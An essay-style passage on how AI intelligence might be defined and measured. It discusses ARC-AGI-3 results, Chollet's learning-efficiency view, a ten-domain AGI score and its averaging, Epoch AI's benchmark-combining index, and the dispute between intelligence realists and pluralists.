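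### Which system is being tested

The last two columns of the table differ so much because of what a model can carry from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. In OpenAI's setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software summarises long histories so that they still fit in the context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple games. The model scored 7.8% in the standard setup and 38.3% in OpenAI's.

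The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by distinguishing general settings from software written for the test. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the company reports them and the cost, but rules out software that contains knowledge about the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6's scores show the reason for this distinction. It scored 97.1% with software that people had written by hand for one known game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill at the known game apparently came from the people who wrote the software, much as C's skill came from its developers.

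This distinction seems reasonable, but it means that the efficiency score measures a model together with its setup. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, but few people would call her a slow learner. The low scores in early 2026 may therefore have understated how well the models could learn, although a model that scored well under both setups would be more impressive.

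How a game is presented may also affect scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. The Decoder drew the opposite conclusion from the 97.1% score, since a model that could not perceive the game would probably not have scored so well. But that score came from one game with hand-written help, so it does not rule out perception problems elsewhere.

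### Priors and experience after training on the internet

Counting actions in a game leaves out what a system learned before the game began. A language model has already trained on much of the internet, and its developers may have added thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet's formula puts this training in the denominator, whether it is treated as experience or as priors, but the ARC-AGI-3 score does not include it. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than its designers assumed.

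Defenders of the tests can answer that only relevant knowledge counts against a system, and that most of the internet is irrelevant to an unfamiliar game. People don't start from nothing either, since they have evolved priors and most have played games before. Hidden test sets also prevent a model from memorising the answers. But a model can learn what the puzzles tend to be like without seeing the hidden ones, and nobody knows how to measure how much of its training was relevant in this way.

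Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before Anthropic developed the model. The ARC Prize team attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. However, The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on puzzle games in particular, though his test cannot identify Anthropic's training data.

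Small models trained from scratch come closer to what the definition requires. One with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Its developers could in principle list everything it learned from. Comparing such models after training them all on the same data would measure learning efficiency much more cleanly than comparing commercial models does.

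### Learning to make films

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 covers only a narrow range of learning. The games are small and self-contained, and they respond immediately to every move. A new film producer may wait two years to find out whether a decision was right, and much of what she has to learn is about people. Scientists in many fields get feedback somewhat faster, but they often have to decide what would count as success. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* notes that ARC Prize calls the test a limited evaluation in closed environments, and says that a top score does not prove that anyone has built AGI.

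Chollet can reply that this is a weakness of the tests, not the definition. His formula allows any scope, so someone could measure how many productions or experiments a system needs before it does the job well. That would be slow and expensive, and people would have to agree on what a good film is. The test designers also argue that the tests exercise abilities needed elsewhere: exploring, setting goals, planning and remembering. They cite recent mathematical proofs by AI as products of the same abilities. This is plausible for mathematics, where a system can try many approaches and check each one. But the proofs are a much weaker reason to expect that a system that learns games quickly would learn film production quickly.

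### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, also put learning at the centre, but they reject the word "general" and propose replacing the term AGI. They argue that people seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

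They want any definition of a goal for AI to be consistent, to describe something achievable, and to let people measure progress. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition describes an unachievable goal, because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks. They consider Chollet's definition inconsistent, because he wants to measure "general" intelligence but admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

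The complaint against Chollet is mostly about his use of the word "general". He states that intelligence is tied to a scope and that the human scope is specialised, which is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues believe. His formula would stay the same if he dropped the word.

Their own proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. It is measured by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that devotes all its resources to one task can usually do it better than a system that spreads them over many. In film production, for example, one system might learn to schedule shoots and another to edit, though neither could run a laboratory.

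Goldfeder and colleagues write that a definition nobody can measure is "not really much of a definition at all", and they think SAI can be measured because speed of adaptation is an obvious metric. The metric is less obvious than they suggest, because speed could be measured in examples, hours or dollars, and systems may rank differently on each. For instance, Astra learned the games in fewer moves than most people, but a run of the test cost thousands of dollars. Someone also has to decide which tasks are important, and a list of everything important would keep growing, like the list Goldfeder and colleagues object to in OpenAI's definition. They could fairly answer that a sample of new tasks would be enough to estimate speed, but OpenAI could also test a sample of jobs.

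SAI also does less to remove generality than its name implies. Someone choosing between two systems that adapt equally fast would prefer the one that can adapt to more kinds of work, and many people would call that system more general. Chollet's formula has the advantage of including scope, head start and amount of practice as separate terms, whereas speed of adaptation alone could not distinguish system A from system C.

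### Dangerous skills that a system already has

Someone worried about harm may not care how a system got its skills. An AI system that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous whether it learned from ten examples or ten billion. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% would have been a poor guide to what it could do. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, cites that score alongside OpenAI's statement that the model had carried out the later stages of another model's training by itself.

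Learning efficiency can still affect how dangerous a system is, because testers can only check for skills they have thought of, and a system that learns quickly may pick up others after its release. A slow learner that started with the same skills would give people more time to notice new ones. But this is a reason to measure learning as well as existing skills. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it rated the model's hacking ability as "Critical" under its own safety rules and restricted requests that could lead to advanced attacks. ASCII.jp reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking skill, alongside its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

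## One score built from many tests

Psychologists usually measure a person's intelligence by giving a series of different tests, such as defining words, solving puzzles and repeating lists of digits, and combining the results into a composite score. Someone who builds a composite score for AI systems doesn't have to pick one ability, such as learning quickly, as the essence of intelligence, but they do have to decide which tests to include and how much weight to give each one. They can take the weights from a theory of human intelligence or estimate them from the AI systems' test results.

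### Ten domains from a theory of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its abilities and its level in each. It divides these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. They use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why people who do well on some tests also do well on others. The theory has a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it.

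Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. A system that passes everything scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

| Domain (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle drops on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
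| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4% | 4% |
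| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has narrower parts with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) counts for 4%, deduction and understanding what other people believe count for 2% each, and planning and adaptation count for 1% each. The adaptation task is to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 got half the marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest, for a total of 7%.

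Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good result on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient for passing a task, because a dataset seldom covers everything the task involves. They also recommend testing a model on reworded questions, because its developer may have trained it on questions similar to those in the dataset. The drawback of leaving the choice of tests open is that two graders can reach different totals for the same system.

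Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 2026 models have no official score, and it is hard to guess what they would get. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems could not gain anything there, but it could gain up to 10% by remembering last week's conversations. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a new benchmark based on a complex board game suggests AI still struggles to learn from experience. This is related to long-term memory storage, though it is not one of the tasks in the definition.

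Weighting the ten domains equally also produces odd weights within them. The speed domain has ten parts worth 1% each, and one of them is moving a mouse pointer quickly. Planning is also worth 1%, although it matters far more than mouse skill in a job such as film production. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to prioritise breadth. They also state that the score measures the abilities of an educated adult, not specialised professional know-how, and that it does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate. A system that scored 100% could therefore still lack the know-how to produce a film or run a laboratory.

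### Human tests given to machines

The score assumes that a test made for people measures the same ability in a machine. Psychologists can treat the ability to repeat a list of digits as a sign of something broader because people who are good at it tend to be good at related tasks. But a language model can repeat a very long list because the whole list is in its context window, the text it can take in at once. This may be weak evidence of how well it would keep track of a film's budget, cast and schedule. Researchers have to check separately whether abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people.

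Hendrycks and colleagues argue that human tests are appropriate because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also argue that tests of basic abilities expose weaknesses that harder tasks can hide, because a system may complete a hard task by working around an ability it lacks. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, developers put an entire codebase into a model's context window because the model can't learn it permanently, and they connect models to search engines partly because models misremember facts. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the context-window workaround to be expensive and to fail on tasks that build up weeks of material.

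They may be right about such tasks, but a workaround is not always a sign of low intelligence. A producer with a poor memory who writes everything down can still run a production very well, and few people would think her less intelligent for it. Legg and Hutter's definition would count only her success. The AGI score is therefore easier to defend as a comparison with human abilities than as a measure of intelligence in any system.

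### Strengths that hide gaps

When scores are added up, a high score in one ability can make up for a zero in another. Suppose system A scores 60 in all ten domains, while system B scores 100 in six and 0 in four. Both average 60, yet B might be unable to see, hear, remember the previous day or reason about anything unfamiliar. Most people would hesitate to call B more than halfway to general intelligence.

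In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that a general intelligence must be reasonably competent in every essential domain because abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning requires working memory, and learning requires long-term memory. On this view, an average score should penalise imbalance across domains.

The geometric mean does so by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them and dividing by ten. System A's geometric mean is still 60, but system B's is 0, because a single zero makes the product zero.

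Fourati thinks that a rule this strict hides real progress, so he combines it with gentler ones. He uses a family of averages that depends on a number *p*:

*average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)*

Here *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the ten domain scores. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With *p* = 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. System B has six roots of 10 and four of 0, which average 6, so its score is 36. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati proposes averaging the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. System A still scores 60, and system B scores about 16.

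Fourati applied this to the domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues:

| Kind of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 |

Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point above the published total of 57. His geometric mean is 16, although GPT-5 scored 0 for long-term memory storage and a single zero would normally make the geometric mean 0. To avoid this, he replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score, which he describes as a minimum detectable competence. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39, and with a billionth it would be about 8. Nobody has measured which replacement value is right, and the final score of 24 partly depends on it.

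The results also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within each domain, GPT-5's score for auditory processing falls from 60 to almost 0, because the model failed the parts on rhythm, music and the sounds within words. Its score for reasoning falls from 70 to 19. He concludes that the domain scores are inflated. But many well-educated people have a poor sense of rhythm, and a deaf scientist would score 0 for the whole auditory domain, which would make the scientist's overall geometric mean 0 regardless of scientific ability. Penalising gaps makes sense only for abilities that intelligence requires, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory classifies human abilities without identifying which ones those are.

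As outside support, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to GPT-5's 24 than to its 58. This is weak evidence because percentages on unrelated scales need not agree. ARC Prize has since listed GPT-6 at 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. If the scales did agree, GPT-6 should also score about 95 on Fourati's measure. Nobody has shown that it would, and such a score would require high marks in every domain, including long-term memory.

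Fourati's basic complaint about averages is still sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept it. They write that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten domain scores as well as the total. Fourati recommends reporting the ordinary average alongside his own measure, and says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

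### Estimating ability from benchmark results

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that does not rely on a theory of human abilities. The ECI gives each model one number, estimated statistically from the model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI currently uses 41 of them.

The index also deals with the problem that a single benchmark can only tell models apart within a limited range. The first GPT model and its stronger successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the much later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Tracking progress over many years therefore requires combining easy tests with hard ones.

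Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the one that exam designers use to estimate how able students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Together they give the expected score:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))*

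This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. Scores stay near 0% while a benchmark is far too hard for a model, rise as the model's ability approaches the benchmark's difficulty, and level off near 100% once the benchmark is too easy. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 2 should score 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A model with an ability of 1 should score 50%, because its ability equals the difficulty, and one with an ability of 0 should score about 27%.

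The slope determines how quickly scores rise. If it were 3 instead of 1, the same three models would score about 95%, 50% and 5%. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can answer one can probably answer most of the others. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a gentle slope, so it can distinguish models over a wider range.

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer program to search for the values that best reproduced those scores. The program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds.

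### Comparing models that took different tests

The 1,324 scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks, and many models therefore share few or no tests. The method compares them through other models. Suppose model X took only an easy test, with a difficulty of 0, and model Y took only a hard one. Both tests have a slope of 1, and a third model, Z, took both.

1. Z scored 88% on the easy test, which corresponds to an ability of 2.
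2. Z scored 27% on the hard test. A score of 27% means that ability is 1 below difficulty, so the hard test has a difficulty of 3.
3. X scored 73% on the easy test, so its ability is 1.
4. Y scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is 3.

Y is therefore 2 units more able than X, although they never answered the same question. In practice, the calculation uses all such links at once. Ho and colleagues leave out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer because those models provide too few links.

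The comparison depends on the models that connect the tests. If Z had trained on the questions in the easy test, the estimates of Z's ability, the hard test's difficulty and Y's ability would all be too high. Comparisons are also unreliable when few results link the tests. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the organisation's work, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Very few results connect these benchmarks to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

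New benchmarks cause a related problem. When nearly every model scores close to 0% on a test, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard, because the curve is almost flat there. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

### What a difference in points means

The benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Someone has to choose a zero and a unit, as with temperature. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

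Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful, and a model at 160 is not 7% more capable than one at 150. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a rise of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's estimate of the length of task a model could complete.

The same difference in combined score can look very different on different benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1% on FrontierMath and 7% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-5, whose combined score is 20 points higher, scored 25% and 87%.

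The equal steps also depend on the choice of a logistic curve. If we stretched the upper part of the ability scale and adjusted every benchmark's curve to match, the expected scores would be the same, but a 10-point rise near the top of the original scale would become larger than a 10-point rise near the bottom. The logistic curve is a sensible choice because it is simple and benchmark scores generally follow an S-shape over time, but the data do not show that it is the only right one.

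By September 2026, Epoch AI had estimated a score of 126 for GPT-4, with a 90% confidence interval of 121 to 130, and 162 for Claude Fable 5, with an interval of 159 to 166. The best score had risen by about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then it had risen by about 14 points a year. Models with nearly equal scores on the index can still perform very differently on a particular kind of task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.6 and 161.1, too close to rank, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in its standard setup.

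### The assumption of a single ability

The method assumes that one number per model is enough to predict its results on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case". They started with this simple version because hardly anyone had tried combining benchmarks, and they wanted to see whether it would be informative. They leave versions with several abilities per model to future work.

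Their main defence is that the simple version works. Its ranking of models broadly matches users' experience, and its estimate of how fast training methods are improving roughly matches earlier research. On average, the single ability accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because they are based on the same scores used to estimate the abilities.

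A better test is whether the score predicts something that did not go into it. Ho and colleagues took METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, used about 60% of the models to work out how those lengths relate to the score, and checked the result on the remaining models. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in task length on a logarithmic scale. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison accounted for a median of 62%. Combining many tests seems to capture something that single tests miss. But METR's estimates come from programming tasks, and many of the benchmarks also involve programming or mathematics, so this result doesn't show that the score would predict performance on very different work.

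The assumption fails most clearly for models with different strengths. Several Claude models beat their expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and fell short of them on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Specialised models can depart even further from their expected scores. Epoch AI rates Falcon-180B and the small programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both at about 114, but Falcon solved 54% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and the Qwen model solved 84%.

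Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, which means it does mathematics about as well as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend reporting domain scores as well as the total.

Even when researchers estimate the numbers from data, they still choose weights through their selection of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much without testing anything new. Subjects with more benchmarks therefore have more influence. Epoch AI tries to collect diverse and economically valuable tests, but Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have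 AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise describes the index as concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

Much of a film producer's work has no answer that a computer could check, so it is unlikely to affect the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A system that produced films brilliantly but could do nothing else would probably get no score, because the general index requires results on at least four benchmarks.

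## The view that intelligence differs by domain

Intelligence pluralists think a good scientist and a good film producer are good at different things, so a single number covering both obscures a real difference. They would therefore not expect better benchmarks to fix a capability index's failure to measure skill at film production. Their case looks strongest when one compares the two jobs from start to finish.

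### From the first idea to the verdict

A scientist usually starts from something his field doesn't know, and he can narrow the question until an experiment can answer it. He can ask whether one protein binds to another instead of asking what causes a disease. A film producer starts from a script and has to judge whether enough strangers will want to see the film in two years. She can't narrow that question much, because a film with a superb first half and a dull second half will disappoint people.

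A scientist needs deep knowledge of a small subject, and much of it is in journals and textbooks. A film producer needs broader knowledge, which goes out of date faster. She has to understand contracts, insurance and financing, and know which director can handle a difficult star and which kinds of story audiences have tired of.

She also has to coordinate people who do very different work. Curtin and Sanson (2017) interviewed a screenwriter, a director, an art director, a costume designer, a cinematographer, a sound recordist and a grip (who rigs the equipment that supports the camera), among others. Any of these people can do excellent work that doesn't fit the film. Research groups can be larger, with thousands of people on some physics experiments, but their members usually share much of their training and agree on what they are trying to find out.

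People also agree less about what makes a good film than about what makes a good experiment. In *Varieties of (Scientific) Creativity*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton orders scientific disciplines from the "hard" natural sciences to the "soft" social sciences. His criteria include how much researchers agree with one another and how quickly their knowledge becomes obsolete. He argues that the same ordering extends to the humanities and the arts, and film would presumably come near the soft end. A film can win prizes and lose money, and nobody has a rule for deciding whether such a film succeeded.

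Judging producers by ticket sales alone would not help much. De Vany and Walls (1999), in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, studied more than 2,000 films and found that box-office revenues have infinite variance. Rare blockbusters dominate the average, which never stabilizes however many films one adds. Suppose a producer's last five films earned $10 million, $12 million, $15 million, $20 million and $400 million. Her average is about $91 million, although none of her films earned close to that. Without the hit, it is about $14 million. An operational definition based on her last five films would mostly measure whether one of them was a hit.

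The screenwriter William Goldman was exaggerating when he said of the film business that "nobody knows anything". Court, Gillen and colleagues present two ways of pooling information that give useful predictions of how a film will open, in *Two Information Aggregation Mechanisms for Predicting the Opening Weekend Box Office Revenues*. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Somebody must know something* points to Hollywood's prominence in world markets, which would be surprising if the studios were only guessing. But a studio's survival doesn't show that it can tell a good script from a bad one. Quartz's *Why Hollywood makes so many bad movies* explains that a studio can also survive by making lots of films and letting a few hits pay for the rest.

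Feedback comes late in film production, and it is hard to learn from. A scientist can often repeat a failed experiment the next week with one thing changed, but a producer can't release the same film again with a different lead actor. According to Harvard Magazine's *Film Flopology*, Disney spent an estimated $80 million to produce and promote *Beloved*, which had taken in only $21.2 million three weeks after its release. By then it was too late to change the film, and nobody could test which decision had been wrong.

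Answers are easier to check in science than in filmmaking, at least in principle. Another laboratory can repeat an experiment, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In filmmaking, people can check the budget but not whether the ending is right.

These contrasts don't exactly follow the border between the two fields. Simonton also applies his ordering within disciplines, for example to separate revolutionary science from everyday research. A scientist who chooses a question to spend ten years on will get late and ambiguous feedback, much like a producer who chooses a script. Scheduling a shoot, however, has checkable answers. Some parts of the two jobs may therefore resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the same job, and "domain" may be too coarse a unit even for a pluralist.

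### Four meanings of "intelligence differs by domain"

Someone who says that intelligence differs by domain could mean any of four things:

1. People need different knowledge in different domains.
2. People judge success by different standards in different domains.
3. Success in different domains depends on different underlying abilities.
4. No common capacity lies behind success in different domains.

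Few people dispute that different domains require different knowledge, and a single definition can allow for this. A film producer who retrained as a chemist would have a lot to learn, but under a definition based on learning efficiency, her intelligence would depend on how quickly she learned it. A single definition can also allow for different standards of success, since Legg and Hutter's formula lets each environment reward something different. A test designer must still decide how good a film has to be to match a given experiment, but that is a problem of measurement, not definition. Only separate abilities, or the absence of a capacity common to all domains, would threaten a single definition.

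The best-known argument for separate abilities is Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. His 1983 book *Frames of Mind* names seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). In Edge's *Liberal Arts and Sciences in the 21st Century*, he says that someone can be very strong in music and not in spatial thinking, or the reverse. On this theory, a scientist would probably rely more on logical-mathematical intelligence and a producer more on interpersonal intelligence. A definition of intelligence would then have to favour one of these abilities or combine them into a score, which requires deciding how much each one counts. Gardner acknowledges that psychologists have never liked the theory. Many object that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well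 on others.

The psychologist John Baer makes a similar case about creativity, which both jobs need. In *Domain Specificity and the Limits of Creativity Theory* (2016), he argues that general skills contribute little to creative work, and that "creativity" is a convenient label for a collection of unrelated mental processes. In an earlier paper, *Why Grand Theories of Creativity Distort, Distract, and Disappoint* (2011), he suggested that the success of physics makes unifying theories attractive, but that nothing guarantees such a theory exists for creativity.

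The evidence on whether creativity is one general trait or several separate abilities depends partly on the method. People's reports of how much creative activity they do in various fields suggest a general trait, while judges' ratings of the quality of what people make suggest separate abilities. *Simplifying Theories of Creativity and Revisiting the Criterion Problem* (2009), a comment on Simonton's article, questions whether the differences are fundamental and proposes a simple theory based on a creative capacity that everyone shares.

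Separate abilities could still depend on something in common. Sprinting and rowing use muscles differently, but both need a good heart and lungs. The ability to learn might play a similar role in intelligence. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, in his exchange with Yann LeCun, called the human brain an approximate Turing machine, meaning a general-purpose computer. He argued that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

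Both sides could be right, because a shared capacity can exist and still be a poor guide to performance in a particular job. A producer may, like the scientist, be able to learn protein chemistry in principle, but a laboratory could infer very little from that about how useful she would be after a year.

### Realism, pluralism and the desert ant

Oldenburg and colleagues describe intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism as disagreeing on three questions:

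| Question | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | One computational process, found in all intelligent systems | Many processes that share no common measure |
| How can people come to understand it? | By discovering the universal process through science | Only by studying each process in the setting where it developed |
| Can people rank different systems? | Yes, by how closely each one approximates the universal process | No, because no universal standard exists |

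One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which lives where there are few landmarks. It finds its way home by path integration, which means keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions to work out a straight line back to the nest. This method works best in the ant's surroundings, but in a forest full of obstacles, an animal that steers by landmarks would do much better. Pluralists conclude that either no method is best everywhere or the best method depends on the context, and they think this undermines the claim that intelligence is universal.

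A realist can answer that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists reply that human observers impose the category of "route planning" on the ant's behaviour. In their view, different agents in different environments face different problems, so there is no shared problem on which to compare them.

The ant example seems weaker than pluralists suggest. Legg and Hutter never claimed that one way of navigating is best everywhere, and an agent would score higher on their formula by tracking its steps in the desert and using landmarks in the forest. Oldenburg and colleagues themselves say that realists need not rank all systems in a single order, because different systems may be optimal with different resources. Even if "getting home" is a human category, someone could put an ant and a hiker in the same desert and observe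 which one gets home.

The pluralist reply is even harder to apply to AI at work. A studio can give an AI system and a human producer the same script, budget and deadline. They may work in completely different ways, but it is hard to argue that they have different jobs.

Much of an octopus's neural processing takes place in its arms, and Oldenburg and colleagues think this makes it unclear what the unit of analysis should be. Film production has the same problem, since no member of the crew could make the film alone, and a test of a producer working alone would leave out most of what makes her good at her job. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out that most AI benchmarks test individual systems working by themselves, although one could also compare machines with groups or whole societies.

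The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a more general reason to doubt that intelligence is one thing. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which she describes five common fallacies about AI. One is assuming that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a human's. Another is thinking that people can describe intelligence "purely", without considering an agent's goals, biases and limitations. Human learning, for example, depends on curiosity and on strategies such as watching where other people look.

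Oldenburg and colleagues recount an analogy that Mitchell borrows from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared some claims of progress in AI to treating the first monkey that climbed a tree as a step towards landing on the moon. The analogy fits Deep Blue well, because making the system better at chess could not have enabled it to produce films. It fits less well with systems that already attempt many kinds of work, because people can see how much each new version improves at each kind.

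### If every successful adaptation is intelligent

If intelligence is whatever mental strategy lets a creature succeed in its own surroundings, as the strongest form of pluralism holds, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly observes that bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as humans, since all of them descend from an unbroken line of successful ancestors. He draws a parallel with intelligence, which he also thinks can't be ranked on a single scale. But a definition this broad doesn't separate intelligent creatures from others. By the same standard, a producer whose films always fail would count as well adapted if she kept her job because her father owned the studio.

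Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that other properties become more useful to pluralists than intelligence, such as how efficient a system is in its environment, how innovative it is compared with other systems, and how dangerous it is to those systems.

A moderate pluralist can avoid this difficulty more easily. She can accept that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which makes a thermostat less intelligent than a dog, and deny only that one number captures how intelligent every system is. People can also combine the two views. Oldenburg and colleagues note that someone might believe in a universal process and still test systems one domain at a time, because nobody yet has a workable universal test.

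### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold a moderate view of this kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
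3. Nobody has a non-arbitrary way to sort these goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts.
4. Therefore nobody can reduce general intelligence to a single scale without making arbitrary choices.

The starting definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, so many realists could accept it. The claim that abilities are uneven is also hard to deny. People can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and almost any human plan would fail at the bottom of the sea.

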